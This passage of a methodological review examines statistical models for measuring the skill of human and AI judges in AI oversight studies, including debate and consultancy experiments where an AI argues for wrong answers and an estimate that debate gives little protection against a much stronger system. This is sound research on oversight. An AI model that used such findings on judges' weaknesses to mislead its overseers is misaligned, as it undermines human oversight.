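| – unscreened raters only | 62 | 33 | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |

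The screened raters had passed short tests of eyesight and display quality and done some training comparisons. Adding the 62 unscreened raters more than doubled the number of raters but lowered the plain model's success rate from 98.9% to 75.3%. With only the screened raters, the plain model did almost as well as BBQ, so screening out bad raters achieved about as much as modelling them.

The judge terms made much less difference to the rest of the ranking. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.921 for all three models on the full set of 28 image methods.

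BBQ and Crowd-BT have equivalent judge terms, apart from the limit on q, so the large gaps between them probably come mostly from how they are fitted. BBQ has one prior that acts like ten extra choices per judge, nine of them informed, and another that pulls the items' qualities together. When Aczel and colleagues made the second prior much stronger in the plain Bradley-Terry model, that model's success rate on the full set of 28 image methods rose from about 77% to between 99.5% and 100%, matching BBQ without a judge term. The rest of the ranking became slightly less accurate. On the 8 image methods, the same change raised the plain model's success rate from about 56% to 72%, still below BBQ's. The headline results therefore overstate how much modelling the judges helps.

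Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells rankings and rater evaluations based on Bradley-Terry models. Mabyduck also paid for the study of the 28 image methods, where BBQ had its biggest lead. The paper discloses both facts.

### Tests with AI judges

Qian and colleagues used eight small open-weight AI models as judges. Their model, BT-σ, divides the difference in quality by a number specific to each judge, which is equivalent to using a multiplier. For each of 100 news articles, the judges compared every pair of 16 summaries, in both orders to cancel any preference for the summary shown first. The researchers recorded which summary each judge picked and the probability it gave to each one. The table gives the average correlation between the resulting rankings and human ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

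| Method | Data | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | probabilities | 0.452 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | picks | 0.473 |
| BT-σ | picks | 0.483 |
| Crowd-BT | picks | 0.484 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | probabilities | 0.494 |
| BT-σ | probabilities | 0.505 |
| Best single judge, plain Bradley-Terry | probabilities | 0.504 |

Qian and colleagues emphasise that BT-σ beat Crowd-BT by 0.505 to 0.484, but BT-σ used the judges' probabilities, while Crowd-BT can use only their picks. The two tied when given the same data, so the advantage came from the probabilities, not the multipliers. Judge terms of either kind added only about 0.01.

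The full panel of eight also did no better than its best member alone. The result is still useful, because a developer without human ratings wouldn't know which judge was best, and BT-σ matched that judge without needing this information.

Across the eight judges, the estimated judge term measured consistency better than agreement with people. Judges sometimes prefer summary A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single ranking can explain. The judge term had a correlation of 0.90 with how rarely this happened and 0.72 with how well the judge agreed with human ratings. Cambridge University Press & Assessment, an exam board and publisher that belongs to the researchers' university, supported the work.

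Xu and colleagues, funded by Singapore's education ministry and their university, also used AI judges. In simulations, they found that the plain model's 95% confidence intervals missed the true qualities more often as the data grew, while their own model's intervals remained reliable. But each simulated judge was equally likely to compare any pair. With enough data from this balanced design, the plain model would still order the items correctly and get only the distances between them wrong. The order can reverse only when the design is uneven, as in the example with X, Y and Z.

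One test on real data used six judges presumed weak and two presumed strong. The judges' multipliers ranged from 0.05 to 3.5, and the two strong judges received the highest, although one of the supposedly weak judges came close. Allowing for these differences raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. But the reference came from fitting the same judge-aware model to the full data, which gave that model an advantage.

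A fairer test used Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two chatbots. Ten AI judges compared answers from 20 chatbots, and the researchers checked the resulting rankings against one based on human votes. The correlation was 0.9955 with judge multipliers and 0.9699 without them. Swapping three separate pairs of neighbours in a ranking of 20 would also give 0.9955, so the ranking with multipliers was almost identical to the human one. The ranking without them was already close, which left little room for improvement.

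Xu and colleagues point out that their model correctly put GPT-4 first, while the plain model put it third. But GPT-4's estimated quality was 0.728 and the runner-up's was 0.725, with confidence intervals about 0.4 wide, so the data can't separate them.

They also report that the judge multipliers made the confidence intervals 5% narrower on average. This comparison is misleading as evidence of a more precise ranking because the two models use different scales. The estimated qualities of the 20 chatbots span 1.31 units in the judge-aware model and 1.93 in the plain one. As a share of that range, the judge-aware intervals are wider, at about 20% against 14%. Some of the extra width probably reflects uncertainty about the scale itself, which doesn't affect the order of the chatbots.

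### Rating the judge against the AI system

In the models so far, responses compete and judges decide the winner. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, instead treat the judge as a competitor. The judge plays against the AI system it oversees, and wins by reaching the correct verdict. Each side gets a rating on the Elo scale, and the judge's chance of winning is

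p = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − judge's rating)/400))

A judge rated 400 points above its opponent has 10 to 1 odds of being right, or a 91% chance. Difficulty here is the strength of the opponent. Khan and colleagues' Elo ratings covered only the debaters, but this framework also rates the judges, on the same scale. Because the questions have known answers, a judge's rating measures how often the judge is right, unlike the judge terms in the other models.

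All the players were AI models. In the debate experiment, each debate lasted three rounds, and the judge could not see any source text. The questions came from four data sets, with 20 from each, and the debaters won if the judge chose the wrong answer. Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater, then compared both with its Chatbot Arena rating, which they used as a rough measure of general ability.

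On three of the data sets, more capable models were better judges but no better as debaters. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, neither rating changed much with capability. The flat debater ratings make sense if the same model argued both sides, because a more capable model argues better for both the right and the wrong answer. The result therefore doesn't show that a judge would be safe from a capable model arguing for a wrong answer against a weaker opponent or none.

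Each data set has only 20 questions, so the results also depend heavily on which questions the researchers chose. If a judge is right about 75% of the time, its score on 20 questions has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Combining results from many judges and debaters reduces some of this noise, but the judges and debaters all faced the same small set of questions, and the model has no term for how hard each question was.

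Engels and colleagues then used the fitted ratings to estimate how well debate would work when the system under oversight was 400 points more capable than the initial judge. They allowed for a chain of judges, in which each overseen model becomes the judge of a stronger one. The estimated chance of success was 51.7%. A single judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, so on this estimate debate offers almost no protection at that gap. They assumed that the trends continue in a straight line and that the steps in a chain succeed or fail independently. The estimate is also based on models available in early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how well current models would judge a debate.

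## How much overlap and data it takes to tell skill from difficulty

To correct a judge's score for hard questions, a researcher has to know which questions were hard, and can learn this from how other judges did on the same questions. Without that overlap, a low score could equally come from a weak judge with ordinary questions or a good judge with hard ones.

### Two groups with no questions in common

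Suppose judges A and B answer only questions 1 and 2, while C and D answer only questions 3 and 4. To set aside the problem of small samples, suppose we also know each judge's exact chance of being right:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 88% | 73% | | |
| Judge B | 73% | 50% | | |
| Judge C | | | 88% | 73% |
| Judge D | | | 73% | 50% |

Under the Rasch model, each chance comes from skill minus difficulty, in logits. Both of these sets of numbers reproduce the table perfectly:

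| | A | B | C | D | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Second solution | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The second solution adds 2 to the skills of C and D and to the difficulties of their questions. The additions cancel when we subtract difficulty from skill, so every predicted chance stays the same. But in the first solution A and C are equally good, and in the second even D is better than A. Collecting more judgments of the same kind can't show us which solution is right, because we already assumed we know the chances exactly.

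Choosing a zero point for the whole scale is a harmless convention. But here each group has its own zero point, and the data don't determine the distance between the two, which is a real fact about the judges. A more flexible model wouldn't help, since it would have even more ways to fit the same table.

Two judges who share no questions can still be compared if other judges link them. If A and B have one question in common, and B and C have another, then all three are on one scale. In most oversight studies, the judges are probably linked this way. Rahman and colleagues, for example, collected almost four debate judgments per claim, which should connect nearly all of their judges unless they assigned the claims in separate blocks. The harder problem is that these links can be too weak to be useful.

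### Linking the groups

We can fix this by giving both groups some of the same questions. Suppose all four judges also answer a fifth question, which A gets right half of the time. C should also get it right half of the time under the first solution, but 88% of the time under the second, so we can use C's accuracy to see which solution is closer to the truth.

This assumes that the shared question is equally hard for both groups, which fails if one group has seen it before or got different instructions. It also fails if the groups use different protocols. If one group judges debates and the other judges consultancies, we can't tell from a shared question whether the first group did better because of its judges or because of debate. To separate the two, some judges have to work under both protocols, or the researchers have to assign judges to protocols at random.

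A few shared questions also give only a rough comparison between groups of judges. If two groups of ten judges share five questions, and each judge is right about 80% of the time, the estimated difference in average skill has a standard error of about 0.5 logits. Individual judges may differ by less than that. Michael and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 0.45 for general skill (a variance of 0.2).

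The other fix is to assign judges to the groups at random and fit a model with a common prior, which treats all the judges' skills as draws from one bell curve. The second solution then becomes implausible, because it makes one group's judges, strong and weak alike, far more skilled than the other's. If skills have a variance of 0.2, the averages of two random groups of ten typically differ by only 0.2 logits. Linking the groups that precisely would take about 31 shared questions. Random assignment is therefore the better option, provided it really was random.

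Researchers can also calibrate the questions in advance. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used the answers of 192 AI models to eight safety benchmarks to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of about 5,000 questions. With these estimates, researchers can place models on the same skill scale even when the models answer different questions. Calibrating questions for human judges would require a pilot study with people similar to those in the main study, because a question that is hard for an AI model may be easy for a person.

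### When strong judges get the hard questions

Without random assignment, the common prior can produce wrong estimates. Suppose a study gives the hard questions to its ten best judges and the easy ones to ten others. The best judges are one logit more skilled on average, and their questions are one logit harder, so both groups are right equally often. If the groups share no questions, researchers who use the common prior will wrongly conclude that the groups are equally skilled and their questions equally hard.

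Adding five shared questions doesn't fix this. Those questions alone give an estimated difference of one logit between the groups, with a standard error of 0.5, but the prior puts the difference within a few tenths of a logit of zero. Combining the two gives an estimate of about 0.14 logits, which misses most of the best judges' advantage. Researchers who know that assignment wasn't random should give each group its own average in the model. This stops the prior from pulling the two groups' estimates together, but the standard error stays large.

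The prior hardly matters when there is enough data. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated eight security products tested against six types of attack. A third of the combinations were missing, which left one weak product tested only on easy attacks and the best product tested mostly on hard ones. Ranking the products by average score gave a correlation of 0.81 with their true order and put the third-best product first. A two-parameter item-response model recovered the true order in all 20 repetitions of the simulation.

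But every product faced each of its attacks 500 times, which gave about 16,000 results for ranking eight products. Rahman and colleagues had only 448 debate judgments for 68 judges. Kang also generated the data from the same kind of model he then fitted, so the model's assumptions were true by construction. His simulation shows that averages mislead when assignment is unfair, but it is weak evidence of how well a model would do with a few hundred human judgments.

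### One debate per judge

Carro and colleagues used a design that rules out estimating individual skill. They recruited about 690 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They excluded those who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast, and some others to balance the groups, which left 507. The claims concerned ten technologies and discoveries, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, argued every side. The debates had three turns of at most 100 words each.

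In the main debate condition, 19 of the 92 judges moved from the wrong statement to the right one, and four moved the other way. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Of the 80 judges who questioned a consultant, 16 moved to the right statement and 18 moved away from it. This is good evidence that debate helped the average judge more than consultancy did.

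The 58% figure doesn't show how much the judges differed. Every judge might have had a 58% chance of being right after the debate, or 58% of the judges might always be right and the rest always wrong. With one judgment per person, both cases would give 58% right answers, and no analysis of those answers could tell them apart. Each judge answered twice, but in this condition both answers were about the same claim, so a judge who was right both times may just have had an easy claim.

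Answers from judges who each answer only once can still show the average skill of a group. Of those who started with the correct general belief about the technology, 70% were right after the debate, compared with 44% of the others. Confidence was also some indication of who was right. When Carro and colleagues pooled everyone who had read a debate and chosen again on the same claim, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

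Using judges' confidence in place of their past accuracy is risky, though. Among people who questioned a consultant, average confidence rose from 57 to 73, while accuracy fell slightly.

### How many judgments it takes to measure a judge

When each person makes several judgments and the question difficulties are known, item-response theory gives the standard error of a judge's skill as one divided by the square root of the information. The information is the sum of p(1 − p) over the questions answered, where p is the probability that the judge is correct. For 20 judgments at 80% accuracy, the information is 20 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 3.2, and the standard error is 1/√3.2 = 0.56 logits. The judge's estimated skill is 1.39 logits above the questions' difficulty, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.29 to 2.48, which corresponds to a true accuracy between 57% and 92%.

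Whether that is good enough depends on how much judges really differ. Statisticians measure this by reliability, the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from true differences in skill:

reliability = variance of true skill / (variance of true skill + standard error²)

With a true variance of 0.2, the reliability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3125) = 0.39, so more than half of the variation among the judges' estimates is noise. A reliability of 0.8, a common target for a test score, requires the squared standard error to fall from 0.3125 to 0.05. That takes an information of 20, or 125 judgments at 80% accuracy.

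The table also gives the chance that, of two judges, the one with the higher estimated skill is actually better, assuming bell-shaped distributions. The last column uses the smaller spread that Recchia and colleagues found, a standard deviation of 0.29 logits, although they estimated it from stated confidence rather than from right or wrong answers.

| Judgments per judge | Standard error | Reliability, variance 0.2 | Chance of ranking two judges correctly | Reliability, variance 0.08 |
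|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.03 | 56% | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 66% | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 71% | 0.21 |
| 48 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 78% | 0.39 |
| 125 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 85% | 0.63 |
| 300 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 90% | 0.80 |

The first row slightly overstates what a study with one judgment per person can show, because it assumes that the researchers know the spread of skill from another source. At 20 minutes per answer, as in Recchia and colleagues' study, 125 judgments would take each judge about 42 hours and cost nearly $2,200. Few research teams can afford that just to rank judges. Carro and colleagues could have limited contamination between sessions by giving each judge one claim from each of the ten topics, but ten judgments would have raised the reliability to only about 0.33.

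Choosing more informative questions would reduce the amount of data needed. On a two-option question, a judge can be right 50% of the time by guessing. If we account for this with a floor of 50%, as in the three-parameter model, a question is most informative when the judge is right about 81% of the time. A study in which judges average 80% is therefore already close to the best difficulty. Maximizing p(1 − p) would instead mean using harder questions, which judges get right 50% of the time, but that calculation ignores guessing.

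Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed about ten questions per AI model to recover its score on several of their benchmarks. They chose each question based on the AI model's earlier answers. In the two-parameter model, a question's information is a²p(1 − p), where a is its discrimination and p is the chance of a correct answer. A question with a discrimination of 2 and a 50% chance of a correct answer has an information of 1, more than six times that of a Rasch question at 80% accuracy. AI models also differ from one another in skill far more than the human judges above. If their skills have a variance of 1, ten such questions give a reliability of about 0.91. Human oversight studies are unlikely to have questions this informative or judges who differ this much in skill.

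The formula works the same way for questions, with the number of judges in place of the number of questions. In the balanced study by Recchia and colleagues, 106 judges answered each question, so the standard error of its difficulty is about 0.2 logits. In the debates of Rahman and colleagues, each claim got fewer than four judgments, so the standard error is over 1.1 logits, which is larger than the spread of difficulties Recchia and colleagues found (0.85). Correcting a judge's score with such imprecise estimates of difficulty adds noise, so the reliabilities in the table are upper limits for a study that has to estimate difficulty from its own data.

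### What to do with a perfect score

One of the New York judges might have been right in all 18 debates they judged. The skill estimate for such a record is infinite unless a prior pulls it toward the group average, which is called shrinkage.

Suppose skills have an average of 1.8 logits, or 86% accuracy in an average debate, and a variance of 0.2. The most probable skill θ for this judge is the one at which the pull of the data equals the pull of the prior:

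18 × (1 − p) = (θ − 1.8) / 0.2

The left side is 18 right answers minus the number expected at skill θ, and the right side grows as θ moves away from the average. At θ = 2.17, p is 89.8% and both sides equal about 1.85. The judge's estimated accuracy is therefore about 90%, with a plausible range of roughly 80% to 95%.

Over another 100 debates, 90% would be a better forecast of this judge's accuracy than 100%, even though the judge has made no mistakes so far. An average judge would get 18 out of 18 about 6% of the time, and average judges are much more common than exceptional ones.

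For less extreme records, a simple approximation is to move the estimate from the group average toward the judge's own result by a fraction of the distance equal to the reliability. A judge who is right in 16 out of 20 debates of average difficulty has a raw estimate of 1.39, which is 0.41 below the group average. With a reliability of 39%, the shrunken estimate is 0.16 below the average, at 1.64, or 84% accuracy.

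Shrinkage lowers the error on average but not for every judge. A judge who is right 98% of the time would also be estimated at about 90% after 18 correct answers out of 18, and would need many more answers to stand out. The estimate also depends on the assumed variance. With a variance of 0.8 instead of 0.2, the same record would give an estimate of about 94%. A study with around 19 judges, as in New York, can't estimate that variance precisely.

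### Shrinkage in reward models

The same method can help when developers train AI models on human ratings. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied it to PRISM, a public collection of ratings of AI responses by people in 75 countries. The raters scored responses from 0 to 100, and they used the scale differently, some giving high scores to almost everything and others spreading their scores widely. Raj trained a reward model on everyone's preferences and then fitted a separate line for each of 1,394 raters, converting the model's reward into that person's score. Each line has a slope and an offset, which he shrank toward the group average with the weight

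weight on the rater's own estimate = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the raters' true values, and V is the squared standard error of the rater's estimate, so the weight is again the reliability.

With one line for everybody, the typical error in predicting a person's score was 25.5 points. Separate lines for each person reduced it to 23.7, and adding shrinkage reduced it to 23.3, so most of the 8.6% improvement came from treating people separately. Shrinkage mattered more for people with few ratings. Separate lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the common line without shrinkage, but only five to beat it with shrinkage. At around three ratings, even the shrunken lines did worse.

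Five ratings are enough here partly because a score from 0 to 100 contains more information than a right-or-wrong mark, and partly because the task is easier. Most of the gain came from the offsets, which measure severity (whether a person scores high or low in general) rather than skill. The reward model's accuracy at predicting which of two responses a person preferred stayed at 68.3%, because each correction is a rising line, which never changes the order of two responses. The corrections also made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Raj warns that people from under-represented groups may lose most if they have given few ratings, since shrinkage pulls their estimates hardest toward a majority they may not resemble.

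### Whether the software finds the right answer

So far, the calculations have assumed that a computer can find the best estimates. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested this in 18,000 simulated conditions. The test-takers were simulated AI models, with skills and questions based on six widely used benchmarks. The simulations covered three common item-response models and compared four ways of fitting them:

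| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Marginal maximum likelihood | Finds the question parameters that make the answers most probable, averaging over the skills each test-taker might have |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Draws many plausible sets of skills and parameters, and uses their spread to measure uncertainty |
| Variational inference | Replaces the exact distribution of plausible values with a simpler one that is faster to compute |
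| Pseudo-Siamese neural network | Trains a neural network to output the skills and question parameters |

Classical methods became impractical on large benchmarks. One of them, Markov chain Monte Carlo, needs computation that grows at least in proportion to the number of skills and parameters, according to *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020). The faster methods could handle the size, but Jiang and colleagues found that they could give unreliable rankings and question parameters when there were few test-takers or when the test-takers' skills didn't follow a bell curve, as is common in AI evaluation. Zhou, Huang and colleagues introduced the neural network method in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, where they fitted it to just 12 AI models and about 42,000 questions.

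Human oversight studies produce much smaller datasets. Any of these methods can handle a table with 68 judges and 121 claims, so there is no reason to accept the risks of the faster ones. But these studies have few judges, whose skills may well fall into clusters, as when a study mixes students with professional researchers. The simulations are a reason for caution here, though sample sizes that suffice for AI models on large benchmarks may not suffice for people who each answer a few questions.

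Discrimination estimates are the first to become unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their AI models into two random halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each, and picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding priors that pull extreme values toward the average raised this to 68% and 76%. Up to 96 AI models in each half were too few to measure discrimination without a prior, so 20 human judges are certainly too few. The Rasch model is the safer choice for them, even if its assumption of equal discrimination is wrong.

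Any study can check its estimates by splitting the judges in half. It can also refit the model with one test-taker left out each time, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) does for AI models, and see whether the estimates change. If removing one judge changes which questions rank as harder, the difficulty estimates are too uncertain to use for correcting anyone's score. Estimates are especially suspect for questions that everyone got right or everyone got wrong. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), which adds uncertainty estimates to the neural network method, notes that parameters are least trustworthy when they rest on few contrasting answers.

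Researchers should estimate how much overlap and data they need before paying the judges. They can invent plausible skills and difficulties, simulate the judgments their design would produce, fit the model, and count how often it recovers the right order. R-universe's *Monte Carlo Simulation-Based Sample-Size Planning for Item Response Theory* is a free software package that does this for the Rasch and two-parameter models, including designs in which judges see different questions linked by a few shared ones. The simulation should include likely problems, such as the best judges choosing the hardest questions, because a design that works when questions are assigned at random can fail when they aren't.

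## Whether a judge has one skill and a question one difficulty

More judgments don't help if the model of judging is wrong. The Rasch model puts all judges and questions on a single scale. If one question is harder than another, it is harder for every judge, and a judge who is better than another on one question is better on all of them. The two-parameter model lets the questions' order of difficulty change with the judge's skill, but two equally skilled judges still have the same chance of being right on any question.

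*Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024) uses a history question and a science question to illustrate the problem with assuming one skill per judge and one difficulty per question. If the history question has the higher difficulty, the Rasch model predicts that everyone, even a historian who knows no science, is more likely to get the science question right.

### More than one kind of skill

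A multidimensional model gives each judge several skills. In CAIMIRA, the version that Gor and colleagues developed, each question has a separate difficulty d for each skill s. It also has a set of weights r, which add up to 1 and measure how much each skill matters for that question. With two skills, the model is

logit(p) = r₁(s₁ − d₁) + r₂(s₂ − d₂)

Suppose the skills are law and medicine, every difficulty is zero, and each question has a weight of 0.9 on its own subject and 0.1 on the other.

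| | Skill in law | Skill in medicine | Chance of being right on a law question | Chance of being right on a medical question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1.5 | −0.5 | 79% | 43% |
| Judge B | −0.5 | 1.5 | 43% | 79% |

On an even mix of questions, both judges would be right 61% of the time. A model with one skill per judge would rate them as equal and predict 61% for both on every question, so a developer using it wouldn't know to send the law questions to A.

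Gor and colleagues fitted CAIMIRA to more than 300,000 answers that 155 people and about 70 AI systems gave to quiz questions, and identified five skills. People did better on questions that required them to interpret indirect clues. Large language models of the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo, did better at recalling specific facts about events and places. This is good evidence that one scale can't describe both people and AI systems, but human judges probably differ much less from one another.

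The model also needs a lot of data, and most of the quiz players had answered only a few dozen questions. Gor and colleagues therefore combined players into groups of up to 15 and treated each group as one person, usually taking the majority answer. As a result, the skill estimates are mostly for groups rather than individual players. The quiz revealed its clues one at a time, and the researchers also assumed that a player who was right after two clues would have been right after three.

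CAIMIRA needs somewhat less data than a standard two-skill model because it calculates each question's weights and difficulties from the question's text. The standard model estimates two skills for each judge, and two discriminations and a difficulty for each question. For the 68 judges and 121 claims in the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, it would have to estimate about 500 numbers from 448 debates.

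If researchers already know what might divide the judges or the questions, they can avoid most of this burden by adding a few terms for that factor and leaving the rest of the model on one scale.

### Skill with and without AI help

An oversight protocol is a form of help, and the people who judge best alone may not be those who make the best use of it. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tested this on data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without an AI model. They used an item-response model that controls for the difficulty of the problems and gives each person two abilities, θ for working alone and κ for working with AI. In outline, the model is

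- alone: logit(p) = θ − b
- with AI: logit(p) = κ + m − b

where b is the problem's difficulty and m is the average benefit of the AI model. GPT-4o raised accuracy by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, by 23. Both models date from 2024, so the gains from current models could be quite different.

A later paper, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), gives more detail on how the two abilities differ. Allowing θ and κ to differ made the model better at predicting answers it wasn't fitted to. Its expected log predictive density, which measures this, rose by 50.9, about five times the standard error of 10.2. People with better theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and think, also did better when working with AI, but not when working alone.

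The improvement in prediction is strong evidence that θ and κ are not the same ability. They could still be similar, because with enough data the same test could distinguish two abilities with a correlation of 0.9. The result for theory of mind is more useful, since it suggests what the second ability consists of. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports something similar from a pilot study of people who made forecasts with AI. Most of them either deferred to the AI or used it to confirm their first guess. A minority did at least as well as a prediction market, and they stood out for perspective-taking, humility and curiosity, not for raw cognitive ability. If judges fall into clusters like these, the usual assumption that their skills follow a bell curve is also wrong.

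A single ability seems enough to describe how well a person works with AI. Riedl and Rosas report that people who benefited most on problems the AI could solve alone also tended to benefit most on problems it couldn't (a correlation of 0.80, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.96). Letting a person's advantage vary with the difficulty of the problem didn't improve predictions over simply subtracting difficulty from skill.

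Riedl and Weidmann also found that people with lower ability gained most from AI. Findings like this depend on the unit of measurement, because the same gain in logits adds more percentage points for someone who is right about half the time than for someone who is usually right.

The AI in these experiments was trying to help. In a debate, one of the two experts argues for a wrong answer, and a judge who works well with an honest assistant may not be good at resisting a dishonest one. Researchers who want to select good judges should therefore test them under the protocol they will use. For this reason, Michael and colleagues' model includes a term that lets each judge be better or worse under a particular protocol. Estimating this term for one person takes many judgments. If a judge makes 20 judgments alone and 20 with help, and is right about 80% of the time, the difference between the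 two skills has a standard error of 0.79 logits.

Help can also change which questions are hard. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used the same two AI models and 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with AI. Chang and colleagues predicted how often people would get a question right with AI from how often people and the AI got it right separately. The predictions correlated with actual accuracy at only 0.55 when people first tried the question themselves, and at 0.63 when they went straight to the AI.

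Some of that shortfall is noise, because each accuracy figure with AI help comes from only about four answers. But Chang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o working alone was right 25 percentage points more often than Llama on average, while the gap was only 5 to 9 points when people used the models. The gap shrank partly because people caught some of the weaker model's mistakes. So question difficulties measured on unaided people may not hold under debate.

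### Judges with different prior beliefs

From 650 candidates, Rahman and colleagues selected 34 judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, with GPT-4o as debater or consultant. The table gives final accuracy, with the number of sessions in brackets. The consultancy columns combine the published results for judges who initially agreed with the consultant and those who didn't.

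| | Debate | Consultant argues for the right answer | Consultant argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 71% (232) | 86% (108) | 29% (119) |
| Sceptical judges | 69% (216) | 82% (110) | 47% (111) |

The groups did about equally well in debate. In consultancy, the mainstream judges did slightly better when the consultant was right and much worse when it was wrong. One skill number per judge can't describe this, because neither group is better in every case. The mainstream judges seem to have trusted the consultant more, whether it was right or wrong. An annotator model could represent this difference using sensitivity and specificity.

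The evidence for that difference is suggestive but not conclusive. The 18-point gap in the last column is nearly three times its standard error, but that standard error treats all the judgments as independent, even though each person judged several claims. The gap is also one of many comparisons a reader could pick out of the results. Rahman and colleagues tested whether beliefs changed the benefit of debate and found no statistically significant effect.

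Beliefs may also make particular claims harder for one group than for the other. Exam designers call this differential item functioning. It occurs when two people with the same skill, but from different groups, have different chances of getting the same question right. The Rasch model can allow for it with one more term:

logit(p) = θ − b − gδ

Here g is 1 for sceptics and 0 for mainstream judges, and δ is how much harder the claim is for a sceptic than for an equally skilled mainstream judge. The next table uses invented numbers for two judges with a skill of 1 each.

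| | Difficulty b | Extra difficulty for sceptics δ | Mainstream judge | Sceptical judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| Claim 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 62% | 82% |

Claim 2 is harder for the mainstream judge and easier for the sceptic, so the claims have no single order of difficulty. The judges' average accuracy over both claims is almost the same, 68% and 66%, so a study that reports only each group's average would not show that they find different claims harder.

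The extra term, δ, brings back the problem of judges who share no questions. If every claim were one logit harder for sceptics, the predictions would be the same as if sceptics were one logit less skilled. Researchers therefore have to assume that δ averages zero, or that certain claims are equally hard for both groups. A study can then show that some claims favour one group more than other claims do, but not that the whole set is fair.

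Rahman and colleagues could not have detected differential item functioning, because their models had no term for the claim. Their study was also too small to measure it claim by claim. If judges are right about 70% of the time and δ is 1 for a single claim, a study needs about 75 judgments of that claim from each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Their study had fewer than two debates per group on each claim.

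A simpler approach would be to sort the claims by whether the correct answer fits mainstream or sceptical views, and estimate one δ for each kind. With 448 debates split evenly, the difference between the two δs would have a standard error of about 0.4 logits. The difference in the invented example is 2 logits, which a study of this size would easily detect.

Exam boards usually want to remove questions that favour one group, to compare pupils fairly. Oversight researchers would often do better to keep these questions, along with others that don't fit the Rasch model. A developer who knows which claims mislead sceptics and which mislead everyone else can make sure both kinds of judge see each claim.

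### Skill that changes during the study

In all the models so far, a judge's skill stays constant from the first session to the last. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) fits a model in which skill can change. The study's 124 participants solved logic puzzles, using five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which most of them could use AI hints, and then alone again. They saw the correct solution after every puzzle.

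People learned quickly. The 75 participants who never asked for a hint placed 2.03 objects correctly per minute at the beginning and 3.86 at the end. A model that gives each person a fixed skill level would average over the two periods and describe neither well.

Wu and colleagues instead gave each person an initial skill and a change in skill:

later skill = initial skill + change

change = α + β × initial skill + γ × independent work + individual variation

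Independent work is the share of time in the middle period that a person spent on puzzles before asking for a hint. The scale assumes that initial skill has a standard deviation of 1. The average gain α was 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.85, so people almost certainly improved on average. The intervals for individual changes were wide.

The estimate of β was −0.53, so weaker participants improved more. Someone who started one unit below average would gain about 1.20 units, and someone who started one unit above would gain about 0.14. The gap between them would shrink from 2 units to 0.94 in a study that took most people about an hour. If judges learn in the same way, researchers who pick the best judges from a short first test will overestimate how much better those judges will be than the others later.

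Some of this convergence may not be learning. A person who is distracted or confused by the interface in the first few minutes is both slow and inaccurate, and the model would treat this as low initial skill followed by a large gain. The model measures skill by both speed and accuracy, so someone who gets faster without making fewer mistakes counts as more skilled, even though a developer who wants reliable judgments cares mostly about the mistakes.

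The results on AI help are weaker. People who worked more independently gained more skill, but the interval for γ (0.002 to 0.246) barely excludes zero, and people chose when to ask for hints. Performance with hints overestimated how well people later worked alone, which fits Riedl and Weidmann's finding that assisted and unassisted ability are different.

Wu and colleagues averaged each person's results within each period, so their model has no difficulty for individual puzzles. They had designed the puzzles to be about equally hard and put them in random order within each period. An oversight study, where questions differ much more, would need to estimate learning and difficulty together:

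logit(p) = θ + λt − b

Here t rises from 0 at a judge's first question to 1 at the last, and λ is the improvement over that time. If all the judges answer the questions in the same order, their improvement can't be separated from the questions' difficulty. Good results on the last ten questions could mean that the judges had learned or that those questions were easy. Giving each judge a different random order solves this problem and requires no extra data.

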